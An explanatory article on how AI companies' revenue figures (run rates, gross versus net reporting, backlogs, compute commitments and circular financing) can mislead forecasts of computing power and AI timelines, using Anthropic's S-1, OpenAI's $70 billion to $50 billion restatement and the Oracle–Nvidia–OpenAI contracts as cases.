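# How overstated AI revenue could distort forecasts of computing power and AI timelines

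## The money figures behind AI forecasts and how they can mislead

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI systems will reach some level of ability, such as doing a software engineer's job without help. Many of them use money figures, such as what AI companies earn, what cloud companies spend on data centers, and what customers have promised to buy in later years. These figures matter because the most capable models take vast amounts of computing power (compute) to develop and run, and someone has to pay for it. A revenue figure that is too high can lead a forecaster to expect more compute than will exist or to expect a given ability too soon, while one that is too low can have the opposite effect.

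### From revenue to compute to capability

Most of these forecasts assume a feedback loop. AI companies pay for chips and data centers with revenue and with money from investors who expect more revenue. Developers use the added computing power to make better models, which bring in more revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, describes this loop. Most of the revenue goes to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

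The step from compute to capability is the best supported. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, estimate that the compute used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. They also describe "scaling laws", the observed pattern that ten times the training compute improves a model's test performance by a predictable amount. The step from capability to revenue is weaker. OpenAI discontinued its model GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied, and Bengio and colleagues take this as a sign that more compute does not always bring proportionate economic value. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result two- to sixfold a year, so some progress would continue even if spending stalled.

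Bengio and colleagues estimate that one of the largest training runs cost about $500 million in compute at the start of 2026, and that the next generation would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. They think chip production and electricity can support the current fivefold growth in compute until about 2030, provided investment continues. If that investment earns too little, companies may cut back sharply, and the growth would slow.

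Investors, as well as customers, pay for computing power. In October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the prospectus a company must publish before it first sells shares to the American public. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), the company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, after raising $65 billion from investors in late May. So an overstated revenue figure need not make a compute forecast wrong in the short run. If investors believe the figure and put in their money, the company can still buy the chips, and problems arise later, when the investors want returns.

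### What each figure counts

The examples in this table are invented.

| Figure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run-rate revenue (also annualized revenue, or ARR) | Recent revenue, often one month's, multiplied up to a yearly rate | Sales of $1 billion in June give a run rate of $12 billion |
| Recognized revenue | Revenue actually booked for a past period under accounting rules | Sales of $0.5 billion a month from January to May, then $1 billion in June, give $3.5 billion for the half-year |
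| Gross reporting | The customer's full payment for a sale made through a partner | A customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $20: the seller books $100 of revenue and $20 of cost |
| Net reporting | Only the seller's own share of that payment | From the same sale the seller books $80 |
| Capex (capital expenditure) | Money spent on lasting assets such as data centers and chips | $10 billion of chips bought this year adds $10 billion to this year's capex, though the chips will run for years |
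| Backlog (in filings, remaining performance obligations) | Contracted sales not yet delivered or booked as revenue | A three-year, $30 million contract has $20 million of backlog after the first year |
| Compute commitment | An AI company's promise to buy computing capacity in future years | A promise to rent $5 billion of capacity a year for six years is a $30 billion commitment, and the supplier may report the same $30 billion as backlog |
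| Circular financing | A supplier invests in or lends to a customer that then buys from it | A chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it on the chipmaker's products: $10 billion of sales, and no money from outside the pair |

A company can choose when to quote a run rate and how to calculate it. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscriptions by 12, and adds the two, according to an unnamed source cited by Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, whom Willison (2026) quotes. OpenAI multiplies its last four weeks of revenue by 12, according to Muppidi's report for The Information, *OpenAI hit $25B annualized revenue by February's end*. That covers only 48 weeks, so OpenAI's method gives a figure about 8% too low.

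A fast-growing company's run rate is well above its recognized revenue, even when both figures are accurate. According to Tully, Anthropic booked $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $46 billion annualized. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gives a run rate of $65 billion at the end of July, 40% higher. But the midpoint of the quarter was mid-May, more than two months earlier, and Anthropic's run rate had risen sevenfold in seven months. Two months of growth at that pace more than accounts for the difference.

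Anthropic's compute commitments are harder to pin down, and forecasters have to choose among several figures. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, finds at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases in the filing, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Tully adds up seven contracts for services and equipment and gets $630 billion, of which Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion (70%). Forecasters also risk counting the same commitment twice, because one that Anthropic reports can also appear in a cloud company's backlog, where it looks like separate evidence of demand.

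### False figures, and true ones that mislead

Some money figures are false. A company might book sales that never took place, or a journalist might garble a leaked number. Forecasters are exposed to such errors because they rely heavily on the press. *Data on AI Companies* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025), the guide to Epoch AI's database of company finances, has a category for figures that come only from a news outlet, usually through an insider or documents passed to a journalist. It grades credible reports of this kind "likely", one step below "confident".

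Anthropic's filing can be used to check some of the leaked figures. You and Bye put the company's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than three times that by the end of March. A smooth tripling from $9 billion would produce about $4.1 billion of sales over the quarter, and a faster rise would produce somewhat more. Tully's figures imply that Anthropic booked about $4.7 billion, which suggests the leaks were about right.

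Even a correct figure can mislead a forecast. Anthropic's official loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026 is a poor guide to whether it can keep buying compute, because nearly all of the loss came from a change in the value of convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares) and involved no cash. Tully reports that Anthropic had an operating profit of $1.62 billion without that change and some other items, including pay in shares.

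Capex can mislead just as badly. Anthropic's capex was only $482 million in those six months, while its compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone. It mostly rents capacity, so the capex appears in the accounts of the companies it rents from. Anthropic has now begun to buy some of its own chips for data centers that others operate. This will probably make its capex jump, but part of the jump will reflect a change in who buys the chips rather than extra compute.

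AI revenue figures also depend on whether a company reports gross or net. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) quotes Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, who says the choice depends on whether the company is the principal or an agent in a sale. That is decided by who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal and reports gross, while OpenAI reports net for certain partner sales. McKenna says that neither is necessarily wrong and that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would lower the company's revenue figure by only 6 to 10%.

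Other figures are correct and measure the right thing but may not last. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, Kahn reports, and many of its contracts let the customer cut back or leave at short notice. Its backlog of contracted sales in June was about $10.8 billion, a little over two cents for each dollar of the at least $475 billion in cloud purchases it has promised to make. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a business that charges by use will always have a small backlog, however loyal its customers. Still, Anthropic says in the filing that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments and that it expects its growth rate to decline.

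You and Bye consider whether the 2026 surge could be a one-off, caused by coding agents (AI systems that program on their own) becoming good enough to be worth paying for. As a precedent, they cite OpenAI, whose revenue grew more than tenfold after ChatGPT launched, before growth slowed to threefold a year. But they expect revenue would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving, since many potential customers have not yet started using existing ones. The loop from revenue to compute can continue through a slowdown in growth, which is much milder than a fall in revenue.

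Sales that depend on circular financing may not last either. The supplier ships the goods and the customer pays for them, but the purchases continue only as long as someone keeps supplying the cash. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting Class N stock as primarily "strategic business partners". That alone does not make Anthropic's purchases circular, which would depend on how much the partners invested and how much of that money returns to them as orders.

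### What forecasters use the figures for

How much these problems matter depends on how a forecaster uses the revenue figure. Often the forecaster wants to show that someone will be able to pay for future compute, such as a training run in 2029 that might cost tens of billions of dollars. For this purpose, it matters most whether the revenue will last, because a run rate that collapses next year will pay for very little. The relevant revenue is what remains after partners have taken their share.

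Researchers also use revenue to estimate how much computing power already exists. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, does not regularly publish how many it ships, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing products. It splits that revenue among chip models using remarks from earnings calls, then divides by an estimated price for each model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that through October 2025, excluding China, the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, for about $100 billion, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, which is decent agreement for an estimate built from sales figures and press reports of prices. By Epoch AI's count, the total capacity of AI chips from all the major designers has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

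Circular financing does little to distort this kind of estimate, because a chip computes just as fast if Nvidia funded the customer who bought it. Nvidia's own cloud division mostly uses hardware that Nvidia has sold and then rents back, which would look odd in a study of demand but doesn't affect a count of chips. The assumed price per chip can distort the count, since $100 billion of sales is 4 million chips at $25,000 each but only about 3.3 million at $30,000.

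The most ambitious use of revenue figures is to treat them as a measure of AI capability, on the theory that customers pay more for models that can do more. In one version of its model, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, relates the leading AI company's annualized revenue to a capability score, extends the curve, and guesses what revenue would go with an Automated Coder. An Automated Coder is an AI for which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group acknowledges that revenue also depends on other factors, such as profit margins and how much compute a company reserves for serving customers. Even an accurate revenue figure can therefore give the wrong answer about capability.

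### How far an error carries

Suppose a company's true revenue is R today and multiplies by G every year. After t years it will be R × Gᵗ, and it will reach some threshold T when

t = ln(T/R) / ln(G),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Now suppose that the reported figure is always k times too high, so that the forecaster starts from kR. The measured growth rate is still right, because k cancels when the forecaster divides one year's figure by the last. But the predicted wait is now ln(T/kR) / ln(G), which is too short by

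ln(k) / ln(G).

This is a level error. The threshold cancels out of the formula, so the forecast is early by the same amount whether the threshold is one year away or ten. With k = 1.4 and G = 4, the error is 0.336 / 1.386 = 0.24 years, or about three months. The next table gives the error in months for other values.

| True growth per year | Revenue 10% too high | 40% too high | 100% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
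| 1.25x | 5.1 | 18.1 | 37.3 |
| 2x | 1.7 | 5.8 | 12.0 |
| 4x | 0.8 | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| 10x | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

An error in current revenue shifts a forecast less when growth is fast. You and Bye calculate, "very naively" in their words, that if frontier AI revenue keeps tripling every year, it will match the present world economy in about six years. If today's revenue were overstated by 40%, the predicted date would be less than four months later. The prediction depends almost entirely on the assumption that tripling continues. Mature technology companies grow 20 to 30% a year, and at that rate the same overstatement would shift a predicted date by about a year and a half.

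An overstatement distorts a forecast more when it also inflates the growth rate. Suppose the reported revenue was accurate a year ago but is 1.4 times too high today, and a forecaster measures growth over that year. If revenue truly grew 4x, it appears to have grown 4 × 1.4 = 5.6x. A three-year projection starts from a figure that is 1.4 times too high and applies the inflated growth rate three times, so the result is 1.4⁴, or about 3.8, times too high. If true growth continues at 4x a year, revenue will reach 64 times today's true level in three years, but this forecaster would expect it to do so in about 2.2.

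More generally, if the factor by which revenue is overstated grew from 1 to k over a measuring period of w years, a projection h years ahead is too high by a factor of k^(1 + h/w). A longer measuring period reduces the error: if the same rise to 1.4 happened over two years instead of one, the three-year projection would be too high by a factor of 2.3 instead of 3.8.

The easiest way to get growth wrong is to mix two kinds of revenue figure in one series. If someone used a net figure for one year and a gross figure for the next, revenue could realistically appear to grow 1.4-fold without any rise in sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, found that the same OpenAI sales came to $50 billion net and $70 billion gross. Putting a run rate after a calendar year's recognized revenue has a similar effect. You, Croxton and colleagues label each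 figure in the Epoch AI database by type, which lets users keep them separate.

The drift can also be gradual. Suppose a company reports gross revenue, its partners keep 20% of what they sell, and sales through partners rise from nothing to half the total in a year. Its reported revenue is then only 11% above the net figure, but a three-year projection from that year's growth would be about 50% too high. If partners' share of sales then levels off, measured growth falls back to the true rate, and the forecaster mistakes this for a real slowdown.

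The same reasoning applies outside accounting. The AI Futures Project uses surveys in which Anthropic employees estimate how much AI speeds up their coding. It accepts that employees probably exaggerate, but points out that this matters much less for the trend unless the exaggeration has been growing.

Understating revenue causes the same errors in reverse. If reported revenue is too low by a constant factor of 1.4, a forecast that assumes 4x annual growth gives dates that are three months too late. If the shortfall arose during the year over which growth was measured, 4x growth looks like 2.9x, and the three-year projection is too low by a factor of 3.8.

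Forecasters can also get the growth rate wrong when the revenue figures are sound. Epoch AI fitted trends to Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue and projected that Anthropic, growing tenfold a year, would overtake OpenAI in August 2026. It also saw signs that Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold a year since July 2025. A statistical test moderately favored the slower rate, which would have meant Anthropic overtook OpenAI in December. Anthropic itself reportedly projected fourfold growth or less for 2026. But by the end of July 2026, its run rate was $65 billion, against about $40 billion for OpenAI, so the slower rate had made the forecast less accurate. Anthropic's gross reporting has only a 6 to 10% effect, far too small to explain the lead.

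## OpenAI's annualized revenue: $70 billion or $50 billion

In September 2026, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. On October 8, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors the figure was close to $50 billion, and technology shares fell. The figures differed because they were calculated with different accounting methods, not because OpenAI had lost sales.

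### How $70 billion became $50 billion

Investors wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, according to Mills. Because Anthropic reports gross revenue, the figure shared with investors was "grossed up" to include the part of each partner sale that OpenAI never receives. The press then reported the result, $70 billion, as OpenAI's annualized revenue. The $50 billion figure uses OpenAI's own net method, which excludes that part.

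*AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) cites an anonymous source who gives the same explanation, but it puts the earlier figure at $68 billion and dates it to August. Mills, whose outlet published the figure, dates it to September.

OpenAI expected its own run rate to reach at least $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. That forecast used OpenAI's net method. Anyone who confused it with the other $70 billion figure would have thought that OpenAI had hit its year-end target three months early.

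The $50 billion figure fits the other evidence on OpenAI's sales, which shows steep growth without odd jumps. Wheatley reports that OpenAI told investors its run rate had grown 77% during the third quarter, which implies about $28 billion at the end of June. *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives recognized revenue of $6.7 billion for the second quarter, or about $27 billion annualized, and cites a Bloomberg report that the run rate passed $40 billion in August.

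A forecaster who put the grossed-up $70 billion figure after June's $28 billion would conclude that revenue had multiplied by 2.5 in one quarter, when it had multiplied by about 1.8. Continued for a year, the first rate would give 38-fold growth and the second 10-fold. When the $50 billion figure came out, the same forecaster would see a 29% drop in revenue that never happened.

The Nasdaq index fell 1.25% on October 8, its worst day since mid-August. According to Wheatley, Oracle, which has large contracts to supply OpenAI with computing power, fell 5.5%, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 8%. The indexes had opened lower before the report appeared, so the report does not explain the whole fall, and technology futures rebounded the next day, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI's $20bn?* (2026). Investors still had some reason to sell, because Oracle and CoreWeave depend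 on OpenAI being able to pay its bills, and OpenAI cannot pay them with money that its partners keep. Investors who had taken the $70 billion figure at face value had overestimated the revenue OpenAI keeps by 40%.

### A $100 sale under each method

Suppose a customer pays $100 to use an AI model through a cloud company. The cloud company keeps $20, and running the model costs the AI company $40. (Both amounts are invented.)

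| | Gross method | Net method |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Fee to the cloud company, booked as a cost | $20 | $0 |
| Cost of running the model | $40 | $40 |
| Profit | $40 | $40 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 40% | 50% |

The AI company ends up with the same $40 either way, but the gross method makes it look bigger and less profitable than the net method does.

The larger the partner's cut, the wider the gap between gross and net revenue. If the cloud company kept $80 instead of $20, gross revenue would still be $100, but net revenue would be only $20. The difference between $70 billion and $50 billion means that OpenAI's partners keep about $20 billion a year, so at least 29% of the $70 billion must come from sales through partners.

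Both methods can comply with US accounting rules because the choice depends on which company controls the sale, and that varies by contract. If the AI company controls it, the cloud company is only a sales channel, and the AI company books the full $100. If the cloud company controls it, the AI company is its supplier and books $80.

Anthropic has a decent case for the gross method. Its IPO filing, quoted in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026), lists the infrastructure costs of serving customers who come through partners as Anthropic's own expenses. A company that bears the cost of delivering a service looks more like the seller of that service than a supplier to someone else. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, told Bloomberg that either method is acceptable as long as a company sticks to it. Critics mostly object to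 the comparison with other companies. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* describes gross reporting as inflating Anthropic's headline figures relative to companies that report net.

To judge whether OpenAI can afford a data center, forecasters need the net figure, or the gross figure minus partners' fees. But a forecaster who uses revenue to measure what AI can do should probably prefer gross revenue. If a customer stops buying from OpenAI directly and buys the same service through Microsoft for the same $100, OpenAI's net revenue falls, even though its models are as capable as before and the customer values them just as much.

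### Why a run rate can be twice the year's revenue

Bloomberg also reported a gap between booked revenue and year-end run rate that looks bad at first sight. Anthropic booked about $4.6 billion in 2025 and ended the year with a run rate above $9 billion. OpenAI expected to book about $35 billion in 2026 and end the year with a run rate near $70 billion. In both cases the run rate is about double the booked revenue.

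Growth alone can do this. Take an invented company that sells $100 million in January and 15% more each month after that. Its monthly sales, in millions of dollars, are:

100, 115, 132, 152, 175, 201, 231, 266, 306, 352, 405, 465.

They add up to $2.9 billion, which is the company's recognized revenue for the year. Its December run rate is 12 × $465 million, or $5.6 billion, which is 1.9 times the recognized revenue even though every figure is accurate. The ratio depends only on how fast the company grows. It is 1.1 if sales grow by a quarter over the year, 1.7 if they grow fourfold, and 2.3 if they grow tenfold.

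Steady growth of just under sixfold over the year would be enough to explain Anthropic's gap in 2025. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's recognized revenue grew twelvefold that year, from $386 million to $4.585 billion. So the gap is not evidence that Anthropic's run rate was inflated.

OpenAI is a useful test because its growth paused. It booked $13.07 billion for 2025, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. By the end of February 2026 its run rate was $25 billion, again almost double, and FutureSearch reports that it stayed near that level through the spring. OpenAI's recognized revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, or $24.8 billion annualized across the two. The gap between run rate and recognized revenue nearly disappeared once growth stopped, as it should if growth had caused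 it.

The expected $35 billion in revenue for 2026 is also consistent with these run rates. If the run rate climbed smoothly from $28 billion to $50 billion in the third quarter, OpenAI booked about $9.5 billion in those three months. The year's total would then be about $34 billion if the run rate stayed at $50 billion, or about $37 billion if it rose to $70 billion by the end of December. The 2026 total will therefore show very little about whether OpenAI reached its year-end target, although reaching it would make a big difference to any projection for 2027.

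Run rates are still not a good measure. Companies have a lot of freedom in calculating them, and a run rate assumes that the latest month will repeat. Damodaran thinks investors who focus on them have already gone off track, and compares doing so to studying a kindergartner's report card. But for companies growing this fast, booked revenue, the usual alternative, can be a worse guide to the next year. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had a run rate of $9 billion and had booked $4.6 billion. It then booked $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so both figures were far too low, and booked revenue was further off.

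### What Anthropic disclosed

Until October 2026, almost everything outsiders knew about Anthropic's revenue came from leaks and company announcements. The company filed its prospectus on October 26 and amended it twice in the next 15 days. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) added third-quarter results, and *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) set an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. The cover of each carries the standard notice that no regulator has vouched for its accuracy, but the figures are better evidence than a leak because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus.

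Rijo's article gives Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025 and for several quarters. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) adds figures for the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Revenue for the remaining two quarters can be calculated by subtraction.

| Quarter | Recognized revenue | Multiple of the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | |
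| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 2.1 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 1.8 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 1.5 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 2.3 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 2.4 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 1.5 |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026, from 144% to 47%. This may be the start of a lasting slowdown, but growth had slowed to almost exactly the same rate at the end of 2025, just before the two fastest quarters in the table. A forecaster who had extended the late-2025 rate would have expected revenue of about $6.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic booked 2.6 times as much.

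Third-quarter figures also allow a direct check of Anthropic's run rate against its recognized revenue, and the two are very close. The run rate was $65 billion at the end of July and, by Ehsan's calculation, about $71 billion at the end of September. If August was halfway between, the three months average $68 billion. Recognized revenue for the quarter annualizes to $67.8 billion, and the match would not be this close if Anthropic were padding its run rate.

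By the end of October the run rate had risen to about $81 billion, up 14% in a month. A year of growth at that pace would be nearly fivefold, compared with 1.7-fold at the pace of the previous two months and 2.4-fold at the pace of all three. As Ehsan points out, one strong month can quickly push up a figure based on 28 days of usage. Anthropic cautions in the filing that its run rate can swing with the holidays and is not a forecast, and that the slowdown it expects may be sharp. The run rate can also include money from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies, and even if it counted their payments accurately, those payments stop if it cuts the customers off.

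Higher revenue does not guarantee higher profit. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to computing capacity rented at short notice, in addition to long-term compute commitments that had reached $895.4 billion.

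The filing also helps show how much Anthropic's partners keep. Haranas reports that Anthropic's fees to channel partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. Anthropic spent only $120 million in total on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2025, so the increase accounts for nearly all of the 2026 fees, which come to about 17% of revenue. The same calculation gives 7 to 8% for all of 2025.

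So the partners' share more than doubled. In late September, 董's outlet, Wallstreetcn, reported in a headline that 47% of Anthropic's revenue depended on Amazon and Google, and that the two took 16 cents of every dollar. If the 16 cents is a share of all Anthropic's revenue, it matches the fees in the filing, and the two clouds keep roughly a third of what customers pay through them. If it is a share of only the revenue that passes through Amazon and Google, their cut is about 7.5% of total revenue, close to what the filing implies for 2025. The filing is the better evidence, so 16% of total revenue seems more likely.

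Gross revenue slightly exaggerates Anthropic's growth because partners' fees have taken a growing share of it. Gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while revenue after partners' fees was 12 to 13 times as high. This error compounds in a projection, but it is small compared with the uncertainty about whether growth will continue at anything like that rate.

### Both companies on one basis

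Anthropic's net revenue is probably 7 to 17% below its reported figure, and OpenAI's gross revenue is about 1.36 to 1.4 times its reported figure. The next table applies these ranges to three sets of figures, in billions of dollars. The Anthropic gross and OpenAI net columns contain the companies' own figures or calculations from them, and the other two columns are estimates.

| | Anthropic, gross | OpenAI, gross | Anthropic, net | OpenAI, net |
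|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized revenue, Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 9.1–9.4 | 9.6–10.7 | 6.7 |
| Run rate, end of September | 71 | 68–70 | 59–66 | 50 |
| Latest run rate (Anthropic October, OpenAI November) | 81 | 68–70 | 67–75 | 50 |

As reported, Anthropic's run rate at the end of September was 42% higher than OpenAI's. If both companies' revenue is counted by the net method, the lead is 18 to 32%. If both are counted by the gross method, it is only 1 to 4%, which is within the error of the estimates, so customers were paying almost as much for OpenAI's models as for Anthropic's.

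According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a reporter in late 2025 that the company's revenue might well pass OpenAI's within a year. That seems to have happened in the second quarter of 2026, when the table's estimates put Anthropic's recognized revenue ahead by either method. In the first quarter, OpenAI's recognized revenue was still higher, even with OpenAI's counted net and Anthropic's counted gross.

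Adding the two companies' reported run rates for September gives $121 billion, a total that mixes net and gross revenue. It is 4 to 11% more than their combined net revenue and about 14% less than their combined gross revenue. An error of this size hardly matters to a forecast several years ahead, as long as the mix stays the same.

Some of the conversion is guesswork. Bloomberg reported that investors tried to restate the two companies' revenue but concluded that they lacked the information to do it accurately. OpenAI's ratio of 1.4 comes from a single pair of numbers, which may not even describe the same month. If Wheatley is right that the $68 billion dates from August, when OpenAI's net run rate was a little over $40 billion, the ratio was closer to 1.7. OpenAI's gross run rate in September would then have been about $85 billion, well ahead of Anthropic's. Mills's date is more plausible,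 but the uncertainty shows how little evidence supports the comparison. The ratio may also have changed during the year, since Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud ended in April.

Anthropic's fees to channel partners may include commissions to consultants and other resellers, which Anthropic would still book as a cost under the net method. The 17% figure would then be too high. But a cloud company that was legally the seller might deduct the cost of running the models before paying Anthropic, which would make net revenue lower than the table suggests.

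### OpenAI's sales after the restatement

OpenAI's run rate was still $50 billion at the end of November, when the company had expected nearly 20% more, according to *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026). Unlike the October restatement, this figure gave new information about demand for OpenAI's products. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, attributed the shortfall to slowing demand from both businesses and consumers. The headline of Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, places the stall after a weak model launch. A source told CNBC that OpenAI still considers the broader trend strong.

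This time there is no accounting explanation, because the figures for September and November both appear to be net. OpenAI's annualized revenue would have to grow 40% in December to end the year at $70 billion. CoreWeave's shares fell 12% on December 4, more than in October, though worries about a late filing by Nvidia pulled down technology shares the same day. OpenAI has cut the target for its current fundraising round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and Deutscher suggests that slower sales may be one of the reasons. If so, the stall has already reduced the money available for compute through a smaller fundraising target as well as lower-than-expected revenue.

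FutureSearch's forecasts for OpenAI show how much a few months of sales can change a projection. In June, its median forecast for the company's run rate in mid-2027 was $42 billion. It raised this to $64.5 billion in August, after sales rose sharply, then to $92 billion in October and $95 billion in mid-November. If OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion at the end of November, it would have to start tripling annually at once to reach $95 billion by mid-2027. The latest forecast may therefore prove too high, but the earlier ones were too low. In July, FutureSearch thought that OpenAI's internal target of $62 billion would require faster growth than the company had ever recorded, but by the end of September OpenAI was already four-fifths of the way there.

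## The 2025 contracts among OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia

In September 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay Oracle, a software and cloud company, about $300 billion for computing power. Oracle needs chips to supply that power. Less than two weeks later, the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. The three companies' figures overlap heavily and all depend on OpenAI's ability to pay, but a forecaster could easily mistake them for three separate signs of soaring demand.

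### The promises of September 2025

Oracle's backlog grew from $130 billion in March 2025 (Fortune, 2025) to $455 billion by the end of August. Oracle attributed the increase to four contracts with three customers, and the Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI was one of them. The reported terms were $300 billion over roughly five years, starting in 2027, for data centers that draw 4.5 gigawatts of power, about as much as four million homes (Li, 2025). This contract made up most of the $317 billion of new business that Oracle had just booked, according to *OpenAI Commits $300B to Oracle in Risky Cloud Pact* (Ticong, 2025).

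OpenAI could not have paid for its contract with Oracle out of its sales at the time. The contract averages $60 billion a year, and DIGITIMES puts OpenAI's revenue run rate in mid-2025 at about $10 billion. Oracle took a risk too, because it had to buy chips before OpenAI paid to use them.

On September 22, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and Nvidia would invest "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed" (NVIDIA, 2025). The companies expected to deploy the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. OpenAI (2025) gives the same terms. Outlook Business' *Nvidia-OpenAI $100Bn Partnership* describes an upfront payment of $10 billion, followed by payments for each gigawatt. A letter of intent usually leaves the parties free to withdraw, so this was a much weaker commitment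 than OpenAI's contract with Oracle.

### Where they stood in late 2026

OpenAI's contract with Oracle is still due to start in 2027, according to IntuitionLabs' *Oracle-OpenAI $300B Deal Explained* (2025, updated October 2026), so OpenAI has not yet had to show that it can pay $60 billion a year. That sum was six times OpenAI's run rate in mid-2025 and is now only 1.2 times its run rate, which was $50 billion in November 2026. But OpenAI also has to pay staff and other suppliers, and its sales have just stalled.

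Oracle's backlog grew to $523 billion in November 2025, when Oracle named Meta and Nvidia among the customers with new commitments. It reached $638 billion in May 2026, according to Oracle (2026), and $664 billion by the end of August. If OpenAI's contract still accounts for $300 billion, its share of the backlog has fallen from 66% to 45%, which still leaves Oracle heavily dependent on one customer.

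Buying the chips has strained Oracle's finances. 财联社's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Oracle's October investor day, puts capex at $55.7 billion for the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, up 162%, and at $90 billion to $95 billion for the following year. In fiscal 2026, Oracle spent $23.7 billion more on capex than its operations brought in. EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026) reports another gap of $5.4 billion in the quarter to August, even though customers had prepaid $11.4 billion. The $288 billion in the headline is for leases that had not yet begun.

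Oracle sold $20 billion of new shares during that quarter. At the investor day it promised to raise no more than another $20 billion, according to *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow* (Dina, 2026). The shares rose 10.7% that day, after losing about 60% of their value in a year. Oracle raised the money in November and announced on November 20 that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". It added that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) notes that Oracle did not identify which reports it meant.

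The statement is less reassuring than it sounds. Oracle has found the money to build, but some of it is vendor financing, meaning credit from its own suppliers. The building will be worthwhile only if OpenAI pays its bills, and Oracle's plan to bring in more cash than it spends by the first half of 2028 presumably relies on those payments too.

Construction is going reasonably well. Oracle's campus in Abilene, where OpenAI trained its Astra-6 model, is nearly complete. Oracle expected to hand over racks of Vera Rubin chips at its next campus, Shackelford, within weeks. That is close to the schedule in Nvidia's letter of intent, but a full gigawatt there by the end of 2026 looks unlikely. Forecasters should count only the part of Nvidia's $100 billion that OpenAI has already received, because the letter does not oblige Nvidia to pay the rest.

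### One dollar in four places

The next table follows one dollar that OpenAI plans to spend on computing power from Oracle.

| Where the dollar appears | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute commitment | $1.00 | OpenAI's promise to pay Oracle |
| Oracle's backlog | $1.00 | The same promise in the seller's accounts |
| Oracle's planned capex | $0.50 | Chips and other equipment that Oracle must buy to keep its side |
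| Nvidia's expected sales | $0.35 | The part of that capex that goes to Nvidia |
| Sum | $2.85 | |

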